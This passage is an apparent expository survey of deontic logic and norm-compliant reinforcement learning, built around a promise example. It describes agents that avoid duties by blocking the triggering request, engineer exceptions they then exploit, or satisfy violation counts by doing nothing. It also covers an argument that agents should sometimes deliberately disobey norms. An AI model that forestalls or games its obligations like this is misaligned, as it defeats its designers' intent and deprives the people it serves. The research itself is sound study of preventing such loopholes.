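One way to write the promise is to put all of it inside the obligation, as O(asked → drive). The arrow is a weak "if", so "asked → drive" is false only when Ben asks and Ana doesn't drive. On this either-or reading, Ana's duty is to make sure that either Ben doesn't ask or she drives him. She meets it just as well by keeping Ben from asking as by driving.

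On the either-or reading, we also can't derive O(drive) when Ben does ask, because there may be ideal worlds in which he never asked and Ana stayed at home. We could derive it if Ben were obliged to ask, but nobody has a duty to ask for a lift.

The other way is to make Ben's request a condition of the duty. On this conditional reading, O(drive | asked) means that driving is obligatory given that Ben asks. If he doesn't ask, the duty is not in force, and Ana neither fulfils nor violates it.

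In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, the designer of a system writes down conditional norms such as O(drive | asked), and the logic has a rule that O(drive | asked) and "asked" together imply O(drive). Conditional norms aren't defined in terms of anything else. If O(drive | asked) were defined as "asked → O(drive)", then "if Ben asks, Ana must give him her car" would be true on any evening when Ben doesn't ask, because a statement with an arrow is true whenever its first half is false.

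| What happens | Either-or reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks and Ana drives him | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| Ben asks and Ana refuses | Violated | Violated |
| Ana switches off her phone, so Ben can't ask | Fulfilled | Neither |
| Ana's phone dies, so Ben can't ask | Fulfilled | Neither |

On both readings, Ana violates her duty only if Ben asks and she doesn't drive, so we can't blame her on either reading for forestalling his request. The readings differ in whether an evening without a request counts as fulfilling her duty. If fulfilling a duty is worth nothing, as Smith and Black hold, this makes no difference to her score. But on the symmetric view, Ana would earn full credit under the either-or reading for keeping her promise by switching off her phone.

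### What it would take to forbid forestalling

The most direct remedy is to add another norm, such as the duty to stay reachable that Owens's account of promising supports. This norm needs careful wording, because if it forbids only switching off the phone, Ana can leave the phone at home. If it requires that Ben ask, she does wrong whenever he takes a taxi instead.

In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, a norm can also be about another norm. Their example is a rule that smoking ought to be forbidden wherever drinking is. We could write O(O(drive) | Ben needs a lift), which means that if Ben needs a lift, Ana ought to have a duty to drive him. She would violate this norm by switching off her phone, because she would then have no such duty. But she would also violate it if her phone died, so we would still need a way to excuse her.

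Another remedy is to rank whole histories, meaning courses of events from start to finish. Ben walks home whether Ana switched off her phone or its battery died, but we can give a lower rank to the history in which she switched it off. But someone has to supply the ranking.

We could also separate the facts that Ana controls from those she doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a system by Carmo and Jones in which a fact can be settled given what people have decided, or settled whatever they might have decided. Ben's being unable to reach Ana is settled in both senses if her battery dies, but only given her decision if she switches the phone off. Likewise, a car's absence is settled in both senses if it was stolen, but only given the owner's decision if the owner lent it.

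This distinction helps us recognise avoidance, but we still need a norm against it. The distinction can even make avoidance easier. In Carmo and Jones's system, someone who has decided to break a promise has an "actual" obligation to apologise, while keeping the promise becomes merely an "ideal" obligation. The encyclopedia article objects that people could then get rid of a duty just by deciding not to fulfil it, even though they could still change their minds.

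### Chisholm's puzzle

The duty to apologise for a broken promise is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises when someone violates another obligation. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that such duties cause problems for deontic logic. In his example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In fact, he doesn't go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version about a broken promise, which we can adapt to Ana.

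| Line | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana ought to drive Ben | O(drive) |
| 2 | It ought to be that if Ana drives Ben, she doesn't apologise | O(drive → not apologise) |
| 3 | If Ana doesn't drive Ben, she ought to apologise | not drive → O(apologise) |
| 4 | Ana doesn't drive Ben | not drive |

All four lines could be true together. But by line 1, Ana drives Ben in every ideal world, and by line 2, she doesn't apologise in any ideal world where she drives him. So she doesn't apologise in any ideal world, which means O(not apologise). Lines 3 and 4 give O(apologise) by factual detachment. Ana therefore has a duty to apologise and a duty not to, which Standard Deontic Logic doesn't allow.

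Allowing duties to conflict doesn't solve the problem, because in this kind of logic a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Lines 1, 3 and 4 would also still imply that Ana ought to drive Ben and apologise for not driving him. Rewriting line 3 as O(not drive → apologise) removes the contradiction, but the new line is uninformative. It follows from line 1 alone, because Ana drives Ben in every ideal world. For the same reason, it ought to be that if Ana doesn't drive Ben, she steals his suitcase.

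Prakken and Sergot develop a more promising solution from work by Bengt Hansson and David Lewis. They rank worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal. O(apologise | not drive) then means that Ana apologises in the best of the worlds in which she doesn't drive Ben. This is compatible with O(drive), which means that she drives him in the best worlds of all.

The drawback is that factual detachment no longer works. If Ana has not driven Ben, we still can't conclude O(apologise), because in the best worlds overall she drove him and has nothing to apologise for. Prakken and Sergot therefore think such formulas suit making the best of a violation, but not ordinary conditional duties. For example, Ben's request should be enough to make driving him obligatory.

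We can still detach the duty to apologise once it is settled that Ana won't drive. The philosopher Judith DeCew argued that detachment should always require this. That seems sensible, since while Ana can still fetch Ben, she ought to get into the car rather than apologise. But if she has lent the car out, it is settled that she won't drive, and under the ranking of worlds she has no duty to drive him. This logic has "ought implies can" built in, so to find her at fault we again need an earlier duty to keep the car.

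Giving each duty a time, so that Ana must drive at six and apologise at seven, doesn't solve every version of the puzzle. Prakken and Sergot imagine a house whose rules forbid a dog. The rules also forbid a warning sign if there is no dog, but require a sign if there is one. The dog and the sign are there at the same time, so assigning different times can't separate these duties.

### Exceptions and the four states of a norm

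Another of Prakken and Sergot's examples concerns a holiday cottage with three rules.

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The owner of a seaside cottage with a fence has done nothing wrong, because the permission for seaside cottages overrides the ban on fences. The owner of an inland cottage with a white fence has followed the rule about colour but still violated the ban, and has to pay any fine for having a fence.

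Some logicians have tried to solve Chisholm's puzzle by treating contrary-to-duty obligations as exceptions. The rule about white fences would then cancel the ban, and the inland owner would owe nothing. Ana could likewise cancel her duty to drive by apologising. Prakken and Sergot reject this approach because a violated duty still applies.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) defines the same distinction for machines. An agent fails to comply with a norm when it doesn't do what the norm requires, but it violates the norm only if no exception defeats the norm. Suppose Ana promised to drive Ben if he asked, unless the road was icy. Her promise can be in one of four states.

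| State of the norm | Has Ben asked? | Is the road icy? | Does Ana drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | Yes | No | Yes |
| Violated | Yes | No | No |
| Not triggered | No | Either | Either |
| Defeated | Yes | Yes | Either |

The icy road is a clear exception because it was part of the promise. The injured cyclist is not one, at least on Ross's view, because Ana's duty to Ben still existed even though it was outweighed.

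A norm's state doesn't depend on what caused that state. Ana's promise is "not triggered" whether her phone died or she switched it off, and it would be "defeated" even if she had made the road icy herself by pouring water on it. Machines that learn by trial and error can discover similar ways to escape a norm, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance.

### Choosing by counting violations

An agent that can't satisfy every norm needs a way to choose which ones to violate. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's system, the designer gives each norm a weight, and the agent chooses the available decision that would violate norms with the lowest total weight.

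Suppose Ana's promise to drive Ben if he asks has a weight of 10, and her promise to attend her sister's dinner has a weight of 4. She can't do both. If Ben asks, she should drive him, because that breaks the promise with the lower weight. Suppose she also has a duty, with a weight of 2, to apologise if she leaves Ben at the station. If she leaves him, the duties she violates have a total weight of 10 if she apologises and 12 if she doesn't. Whatever the weights, violating both duties to Ben is worse than violating only the first, so Chisholm's contradiction never arises.

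Weights are less suitable for exceptions. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving the more specific norm a higher weight, so that the agent follows it when the two conflict. But the agent still violates the general norm and is penalized for it, as if the owner of the seaside cottage had to pay a small fine. This is reasonable for Ana's duty to Ben when she helps the cyclist, but a true exception is better written into the norm's condition.

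Counting violations also favours forestalling an obligation. If Ana can decide whether Ben asks, she can switch off her phone and go to the dinner with a total violation weight of 0, whereas driving him would give a total of 4. An agent that minimises violations would have to switch off the phone. A norm against switching it off would change the result only if its weight were more than 4. At a weight of 3, Ana would still switch off the phone and violate that norm.

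This is another form of the asymmetric view. The same arithmetic also favours Stacey's decision to warn the dean, which seemed right, so the designer can't simply forbid agents to prevent duties from arising. The extra norm has to cover Ana's phone but not Stacey's warning.

### Violations by the facts and by the agent's beliefs

Ana can only act on her beliefs, which may be wrong. Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore count violations in two ways. The objective count uses the facts. The subjective count uses the agent's beliefs and, where the agent is unsure, assumes the worst case those beliefs allow.

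They illustrate this with a self-driving car that has an emergency vehicle behind it. The car ought to move right to let the vehicle pass (weight 1), but must not move right if there is a cyclist there (weight 2). It doesn't know whether there is one. Staying put has a subjective and an objective cost of 1. Moving right has a subjective cost of 2, because there might be a cyclist, so the car should stay put. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right has an objective cost of 0, and the car has held up the emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

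In Ana's case, driving Ben always costs 4, because she misses the dinner. The cost of going to the dinner depends on what Ben has done and what she believes.

| Has Ben asked? | What Ana believes | Objective cost of dinner | Subjective cost of dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | He has asked | 10 | 10 |
| Yes | He hasn't asked | 10 | 0 |
| No | He has asked | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | She isn't sure | 10 | 10 |
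| No | She isn't sure | 0 | 10 |

Suppose Ben's message never arrives and Ana goes to the dinner, sure that he has found another way home. She has violated her duty by the facts, but few people would blame her. Now suppose Ben took a taxi and never wrote, but Ana thinks he has asked and goes to the dinner anyway. She has violated no duty by the facts, but she was willing to leave him at the station. The subjective count is closer to blame in both cases because, as in the path model, blame depends on what the agent thought she was doing.

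The subjective count still doesn't measure blame. It takes Ana's beliefs as given, so if she has talked herself into thinking that Ben doesn't need her, her count is 0. It also ignores probability, so going to the dinner has a count of 10 whether she thinks it 1% or 80% likely that Ben has asked. Engesser and Ciabattoni defend the worst-case rule by arguing that assuming the best would be unrealistic, and that averaging would be unjustified because the possibilities may not be equally likely.

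The worst-case rule at least prevents Ana from gaining by leaving Ben's message unread. As long as she thinks he may have asked, the dinner carries a penalty of 10. But this protection can disappear if the designer says she must drive only when she *believes* that Ben has asked, because she can then keep the duty from arising by not reading the message. Leaving it unread doesn't help her if she must drive whenever she *can't rule out* that he has asked. Engesser and Ciabattoni draw this distinction for the car, which should keep left if it can't rule out a cyclist, not only if it believes there is one.

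Norms that depend on belief have a practical advantage. If every norm's condition concerns only the agent's beliefs, and the agent has a settled view on each norm, the subjective count has a single value for each decision. If those beliefs are also correct, the objective count is the same. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that a computer can then efficiently translate the choice into a standard problem called weighted partial MaxSAT, in which some statements must be true and others carry a penalty if they are false. Programs for solving such problems already exist, but Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet tested the translation on realistic cases.

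Some laws also impose duties that depend on belief. Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if they "consider or have reason to consider" that it breaks the rules. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) classes this as a contrary-to-duty obligation, since the systems should have followed the rules in the first place. Strictly speaking, though, the duty doesn't depend on an actual violation, because a provider with good but misleading evidence of one must also act. The words "have reason to consider" mean that a provider can't escape the duty by ignoring the evidence it has. A similar clause in Ana's promise would cover the unread message.

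### Deriving duties from expected utility

So far, someone has had to write down each duty, but *expected act utilitarianism*, a logic for agents that act under uncertainty, derives duties from the values of whole histories. Under the definition in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024), an agent ought to bring something about if every action with the highest expected value guarantees it.

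Suppose a history is worth 10 if Ana leaves her phone on and drives Ben, 0 if she leaves it on and refuses him, and 3 if she switches it off. Ben will certainly ask for a ride if he can reach her. We value an action by assuming that the agent will make the best choices afterwards. Leaving the phone on is therefore worth 10 and switching it off is worth 3, so Ana ought to leave it on.

At noon, however, we can't yet derive a duty to drive Ben, because leaving the phone on doesn't guarantee that Ana will drive him. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add "strategic" obligations, which cover whatever the agent would bring about by following the best plan from start to finish. Her best plan is to leave the phone on and then drive, so she has a strategic obligation to do both.

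The main difficulty is where the values come from. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It gets 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so the best policy on points alone is to take the shortest route. The drone should also avoid a children's playground, but that duty can't come from points for fast delivery. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) explains that such a duty presupposes a second, moral set of values, which its method never specifies. The method instead treats the duty as a constraint and looks for the policy that earns the most points while satisfying it.

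Writing out the moral values may be impossible if the agent has to receive them step by step. Other researchers have proved that some requirements about sequences of events can't be expressed as rewards of that kind, and Makarova and Abbas suspect the same is true of theirs. We would then have to assign values to whole histories, which requires a criterion for which histories are best, and that is more or less what we wanted the logic to provide. For example, Ana ought to leave her phone on because switching it off is worth only 3, but we gave it a 3 because we already thought she shouldn't switch it off.

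## How can a machine be trained to meet its obligations instead of avoiding them?

Somebody has to supply the rewards from which a machine learns, just as somebody has to supply the values in a logic of obligation. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a number after each one, positive for a reward and negative for a penalty. Over thousands or millions of attempts, the agent estimates the total reward each action will lead to in each situation, and comes to choose the actions with the highest estimates. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 100 two steps from now counts as 81. The agent learns about its designer's wishes only through these numbers, so if avoiding a duty brings more reward than meeting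 it, the agent will tend to learn to avoid it.

### Rewarding kept duties or penalising broken ones

Suppose Ana has a self-driving car that earns 6 points an hour for delivering parcels in the evening. If Ben asks for a ride home, the car must drive him, which takes an hour. The designer could give the car 10 points whenever it meets this duty, or take away 10 points whenever it breaks the duty.

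| What the car does | Points for deliveries | Total with the reward | Total with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Ben ask and drives him home | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lets Ben ask and goes on delivering | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| Blocks Ben's messages and goes on delivering | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the penalty, the car scores highest by blocking Ben's messages. The reward seems better, because the car then scores highest by driving him home. But the reward is just as large on a fine evening when Ben would rather walk, so the car gains 4 points by offering him lifts until he gives in and asks for one.

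Changing the size of the reward doesn't help. If the reward is more than 6, the car gains by soliciting requests, and if it is less than 6, the car gains by blocking them. Combining the reward with the penalty only makes refusing worse.

Like the asymmetric view, the penalty alone gives no credit for fulfilling a duty. It therefore favours forestalling duties, as counting violations did in the logic. The designer could add a penalty for blocking messages, but would have to anticipate this tactic, and an agent that learns by trial and error may find another way to avoid the duty.

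The designer could also give the car 10 points whenever Ben gets home comfortably, however he does it. The car then has no reason to solicit requests on fine evenings or to block them on wet ones. This works only if the designer can measure Ben's comfort, and it replaces the duty with a concern for Ben's welfare.

### Restraining bolts

In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the "restraining bolt", named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes rules in a formal language for describing sequences of events, and the agent gets an extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a rule.

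This causes trouble with conditional duties, because a conditional rule also counts as satisfied when its condition is false. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. A car would be rewarded whenever there were no pedestrians, and might delay reaching its destination to keep collecting rewards.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show that sometimes no reward will work. In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for gathering wood or ore and another 100 for each load it brings to market. It must not take wood from trees, and it gets a reward of r at every step when it isn't breaking this rule. It starts in a dangerous area, where bandits attack, and has three plans to choose from:

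- fight its way out, leave the tree alone and take ore to market,
- do the same but cut the tree as well, or
- stay where it is and keep trying to escape, which never works, until the game ends with a penalty of 50.

Cutting the tree brings 50 points at once and another 100 six steps later, worth about 53 after discounting. The merchant will therefore leave the tree alone only if r is more than 103.1. But under the third plan the merchant collects r for fifteen steps instead of ten, so the merchant will go to market only if r is less than 59.99, and no value of r meets both conditions.

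Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method. Their "normative restraining bolt" penalises violations and gives no reward for compliance. It monitors each norm for violations, such as the agent failing to do what the norm requires when the trigger is present. It can also monitor duties to achieve something before a deadline or to keep something up until then. After a violation, the monitor resets so that the agent is penalised again if it breaks the norm again.

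They tested the method with three sets of norms on a larger map, choosing the penalties by trial and error.

| Norms | Penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas, but if attacked in one, hand over your goods | 5 and 120 | It handed over its goods in the first area, which it had to cross, and went round the second |
| Don't take wood unless you are carrying none | 100, cancelled if the exception applies | It took wood once |
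| Reach the market before sunset | 50 | It took a shorter, less profitable route |

The first set includes a contrary-to-duty obligation, which requires the merchant to hand over the goods after entering a dangerous area. Because each norm has its own penalty, the merchant still has a reason to do the next best thing after breaking the main rule. Without resetting, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second dangerous area after being penalized for entering the first.

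A weakness of the second set is that a merchant could throw away its wood and then take more without a penalty. The game deducts points for unloading goods away from the market, but the bolt itself does nothing to discourage it.

### Ranking the norms

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's (2025) sequel, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, lets the designer rank the norms instead of guessing penalties. The method treats each norm as a separate objective, with its own estimate of future violations. It finds the policies that would each be best under some set of penalties, picks the one that fits the ranking, and calculates the smallest penalties that would make the agent choose it.

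In one test, the merchant's most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to stay out of dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one such area. Trained with only the penalty for entering dangerous areas, the merchant learned to comply by walking in circles near its home until time ran out. Trained with both norms, it crossed the unavoidable area but stayed out of another, although the route through that one offered more to gather.

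The calculated penalty was 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline was the more important norm. Presumably a small penalty was enough to get the merchant to the market, where it made its money, but it took a large one to make it give up the profitable route. The size of a penalty therefore reflects how tempting it is to break the norm rather than how serious the violation is.

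The calculation also showed that some of the earlier penalties had been larger than necessary. A penalty of 2.9 instead of 5 was enough for the norm about dangerous areas, and 67.7 instead of 120 was enough for the norm about handing over goods.

Because the agent keeps a separate estimate for each norm, the designer can switch norms on and off without retraining it. In another test, the permission to take some wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and then left the trees alone.

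Neufeld and colleagues prove that if the norms never conflict, the best policy minimizes the expected number of violations of each norm. But later violations count for less, so an agent can improve its score by postponing one. The guarantee also covers only violations, and Ana's car commits none if it blocks Ben's messages. An agent could therefore meet the guarantee while preventing every burdensome duty from arising.

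Finding the penalties also takes a lot of computation. For this small map, finding two took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

### Bolts for larger problems

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) adapts the method to agents that use neural networks and tests it on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, eating pellets for 10 points each, and loses if caught by a ghost. After eating a "power pellet", the player can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each.

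They also dropped the strict ranking. If a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions, a strict ranking will keep it in the garage forever, because there is no risk of a collision there. They instead gave higher-ranked norms more weight, but let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one. They chose the penalties by trial rather than calculation, testing 100 combinations for each set of norms, with values between 50 and 5,000, and keeping the one whose policies scored best.

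Their "vegan" norm bans eating ghosts, their "vegetarian" norm permits eating only the blue one, and their "hungry" norm requires the agent to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points. Another norm requires the agent to give up a turn after eating a ghost. The table shows averages per game for the learning method they preferred in each case.

| Norms | Violations | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable (it ate about 3.7 ghosts) | 84% |
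| Vegan | 0.009 | 93% |
| Vegetarian | 0.053 | 90% |
| Hungry | 0.056 | 83% |
| Hungry and vegan | 0.036 of hungry, 1.03 of vegan | 82% |
| Hungry and vegan, giving up a turn after eating a ghost | 0.033 of hungry, 1.10 of vegan, 0.003 of the last norm | 90% |

When the hungry and vegan norms conflicted, the agent usually ate one ghost, as the higher-ranked hungry norm required, and then stopped. It nearly always gave up its turn afterwards. On the vegan norms, the method did better than two planning-based methods, which averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations.

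The other learning method did badly when the hungry and vegan norms conflicted. Its agent broke the hungry norm in about 41% of games and ate only 0.09 ghosts per game. Reaching 100 points without eating a ghost breaks the hungry norm, so in about half its games the agent must have complied with both norms by eating no ghosts and scoring under 100. A ghost may have caught it early, or it may have learned to keep its score low, but both outcomes look like successes if only violations are counted.

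Agents that learned from images of the screen obeyed the simple bans but could not handle the conflicting norms. The penalty for not eating a ghost comes only when the score reaches 100, and the agents did not learn to connect it with their earlier failure to eat one.

### Keeping duties out of the score

A designer can also leave the rewards unchanged and check the agent's choices. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added a logical reasoning program to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. Before each move, this "normative supervisor" removes any action that would break a norm, and the agent picks the best remaining action. The designer can change the norms without retraining the agent and can see which rule excluded an action.

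If every action would break a norm, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and picks the action with the highest score. A kept norm can therefore cancel out a broken one, as on the symmetric view. The supervisor also considers only the next move, so the agent can end up in a situation where every action breaks a norm. Alcaraz notes that in later work by Neufeld, an agent committed violations in such deadlocks that it could have avoided entering.

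*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates agents that gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. An obligation has a precondition that triggers it, a postcondition that discharges it, and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

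Each agent normally plans to gather as many apples as it can while respecting prohibitions, without considering the burden of any future obligations. When an obligation's precondition becomes true, the agent switches to a second mode and looks for the most efficient way to bring about the postcondition. If several obligations apply, it handles them in the order they arose.

Such a planner has no reason to avoid triggers, because it doesn't take the duty into account until the duty applies. It also has no reason to seek duties out, because it is rewarded for meeting one only in the second mode. If Ana's car worked like this, it would neither block Ben's messages nor ask for them.

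But it could easily make itself unable to meet an obligation by accident. If somebody offered to rent the car from noon to midnight, it would accept, because its duty to Ben wouldn't yet count, and at six it would be unable to drive him. A person who planned like this would never try to get out of a promise but would often be unable to keep one.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan studied how agents learn norms by watching others, and did not test for avoidance. Their experiments showed that an agent can also fail to learn that a duty exists. Within 300 steps, a newcomer learned most of the five norms its neighbours followed, but it gave an average probability of only 0.4 to a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such duty.

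In another experiment, newcomers gradually replaced the experienced agents. A ban on eating too many apples survived this easily, but the agents eventually forgot all their original obligations. One likely reason is that every ten steps each agent chose again which uncertain norms to follow, so it could abandon a duty halfway through.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little's agent learns its duties by watching others shop in a simulated supermarket, without rewards or penalties for those duties. If everyone it observes in a given situation does the same thing, it treats that action as obligatory and always does it. If they do different things, it treats the actions it saw as permitted and learns which is best. It treats everything else as forbidden.

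An agent like this won't discover a way to avoid a duty unless a demonstrator has used it. But it can't distinguish duties from habits, so if everyone took the same route to the milk, it would treat that route as obligatory. It also relies on actions always having the expected effect.

### Exceptions that an agent creates for itself

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that follow the formal rules of a norm but use loopholes to get round its purpose. Alcaraz develops the idea for one kind of loophole, in which the agent brings about an exception to a norm and then exploits it.

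In one version of Pac-Man, the agent must not eat ghosts, but it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent gains by approaching orange ghosts to eat them. This breaks no rule, so a penalty for violations won't stop it.

People avoid obligations too. Dog adoptions rose during the Covid lockdowns, partly, it seems, because people could leave home to walk a dog. Alcaraz doubts that a law could fairly prevent this, because it would also affect people who simply wanted a dog, and people have a right to adopt one for any reason. Machines have no such rights, so he thinks we can demand more of them.

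His method uses two functions for each norm. C is 0 if the agent's action complies with the norm and −1 if it doesn't. D is 0 if no exception defeats the norm and −1 if one does. A violation is V = min(0, C − D), the smaller of zero and the difference.

| What Pac-Man does | C | D | C − D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a ghost alone when no exception applies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eats a ghost when no exception applies | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
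| Eats an orange ghost next to it | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves an orange ghost next to it alone | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Taking the minimum means the agent gets no reward in the last row for obeying a norm that doesn't apply. The problem is in the third row, where V is 0 whether the orange ghost cornered Pac-Man or Pac-Man went looking for it.

To tell these cases apart, the agent also learns to predict how likely each action is to lead to a norm's defeat. According to Alcaraz, the agent is responsible for the defeat if another action would have made it less likely. Pac-Man is responsible if it turned right when it could have turned left, away from the orange ghost, but not if the ghost would have reached it whatever it did. Similarly, if Ana's promise makes an exception for icy roads, she is responsible for the exception applying if she pours water on the road, but not if there is a frost.

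The agent keeps a record of any norm whose defeat it was responsible for. The method then counts a further kind of failure, C†, which is −1 if the agent does not comply with such a norm. In effect, the agent is still held to a norm after creating an exception to it.

This is too strict if the agent had a good reason for creating the exception. Alcaraz therefore allows two excuses for not complying with a defeated norm. Either something else defeated it and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal, or the agent defeated it while properly pursuing another goal and had no other compliant way to reach that goal. (His definition literally requires both excuses at once, but his examples make sense only if one is enough.)

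He proposes three methods, each of which gives the agent a strict order of priorities.

| Method | Priorities, from first to last |
|---|---|
| Lex | Fewest violations (V), fewest failures after creating an exception (C†), most reward |
| Lex-C | V, C†, most goals reached, fewest failures to comply of any kind (C), most reward |
| Lex-O | The same as Lex-C, but C† overlooks exceptions that the agent created while properly pursuing another goal |

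### Six test cases

Alcaraz compared these methods with a policy that simply maximises reward. The second column gives what he considers the right behaviour.

| Situation | Right behaviour | Methods that get it right |
|---|---|---|
| A car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is blocked and there is no other route. | Drive on the pavement | All, including the reward-maximising policy |
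| The road is blocked, but there is a longer route. | Take the longer route | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| A household may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than the ideal amount of shared energy. It could use slightly less in order to buy cheap power and store it. | Use the ideal amount and buy none | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| The household uses less because it gives some energy to its neighbours. | Share the energy and also buy from the grid | Lex-O |
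| A tram may speed only if it is late. It could wait for more passengers and then speed. | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| The stop is very busy, so waiting there serves a goal of its own. | Wait, keep to the speed limit, and spend less time at the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

The reward-maximising policy was right in one case, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. The fourth case is debatable, and Alcaraz recommends Lex-C to anyone who thinks a generous household still shouldn't profit from the exception.

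The comparison makes the methods look somewhat better than it should, because the reward-maximising policy has no reason to respect norms and breaks the rule in three of the cases. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that minimises violations first and then maximises reward. Such an agent would still make the tram late on purpose and then speed, because this earns more reward and violates nothing.

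The tests are also tiny, each with only a handful of situations in which every action has a predictable result. If results were uncertain, the test for responsibility could be too harsh, because raising the chance of an exception from 10% to 11% would count against the agent just as raising it to 90% would. A strict order of priorities would also lead again to the car that never leaves its garage. Alcaraz suggests allowing a margin of tolerance at each step.

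Lex-C and Lex-O also need somebody to label the agent's goals, because the labels determine which reasons for creating an exception are acceptable. In both the fifth and sixth cases, the tram makes itself late by waiting for more passengers. This is excused only in the sixth, where the designer labelled picking up more passengers as a goal and not just a source of reward. Excusing the delay is reasonable if the busy stop needs more time, but a designer could excuse almost any avoidance by labelling its result a goal.

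Agents could also create exceptions for each other. Suppose two trams block each other until both are late, and then both speed. Neither is responsible for its own lateness, so under these methods neither is at fault. Alcaraz acknowledges this problem but leaves it unsolved.

The methods also don't cover forestalling, because a norm that never comes into force has not been defeated. If Ana's car blocks Ben's messages, C and D are both 0. If we rewrote the duty as "drive Ben home, unless he hasn't asked", blocking his messages would create an exception, and the car would be responsible for it. But the car would also be responsible if it merely failed to remind Ben to ask, since a reminder would have made the exception less likely. To stay blameless, it would have to prompt Ben until he asked or drive him home unasked. The car would be soliciting duties again, and Stacey, the technician, would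 be at fault for warning the dean that she would be busy. The contract rules about triggers distinguish between preventing a request and not encouraging one, but this test does not.

### When a machine should disobey

A perfectly obedient machine might not be desirable. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that intelligent agents should be able to break norms on purpose, because no set of norms will fit every situation. For example, a guide dog robot ought to ignore its owner's command to cross if a car is running the red light. The paper distinguishes four kinds of disobedience, each calling for a different response from whoever enforces the norms.

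| Kind | Example | The agent's attitude | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A robot taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | It hides the violation and hopes to escape the penalty | Penalise it and check the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | It doesn't mind being seen and expects no penalty | Record the violation but waive the penalty |
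| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post images that a social media platform bans as explicit, although such images can help people check for breast cancer | They want the violation seen, accept the penalty and call for a new rule | Penalise them and consider changing the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its rich owner wants to show that fines don't matter | It wants both attention and the penalty | Penalise it, ignore it as a protest, and review the penalties |

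They separate all of these from unintentional violations, which an agent may have an excuse for. Their "justified exception" does not defeat the norm in Alcaraz's sense, so the speeding taxi still violated the norm, much as Ana still broke her promise when she helped the cyclist.

A restraining bolt would penalise the taxi equally whether it acted to save time or to save its passenger, unless the designer had included a provision for the emergency. The scheme proposed by Slavkovik and colleagues can treat the two cases differently because it requires the agent to give its reasons and checks them against the evidence. They have not tested the scheme, and it depends on agents giving honest reasons or leaving enough evidence to expose dishonest ones.

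It would also miss avoidance, because it first checks whether the agent has broken a norm that was in force and, if not, classifies the case as obedient without considering the agent's reasons. A taxi that made itself late so that it could speed legally would pass this check, and so would a car that blocked Ben's messages.

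## How can a machine take obligations into account when it assigns blame?

A machine that looks only for broken norms finds nobody to blame when Ana's car blocks Ben's messages. It could instead start from the harm, such as Ben's wet walk home, and calculate how much each person's choice contributed to it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose a formula for this in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, which gives each person a "degree of blameworthiness" from 0 to 1.

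### The formula

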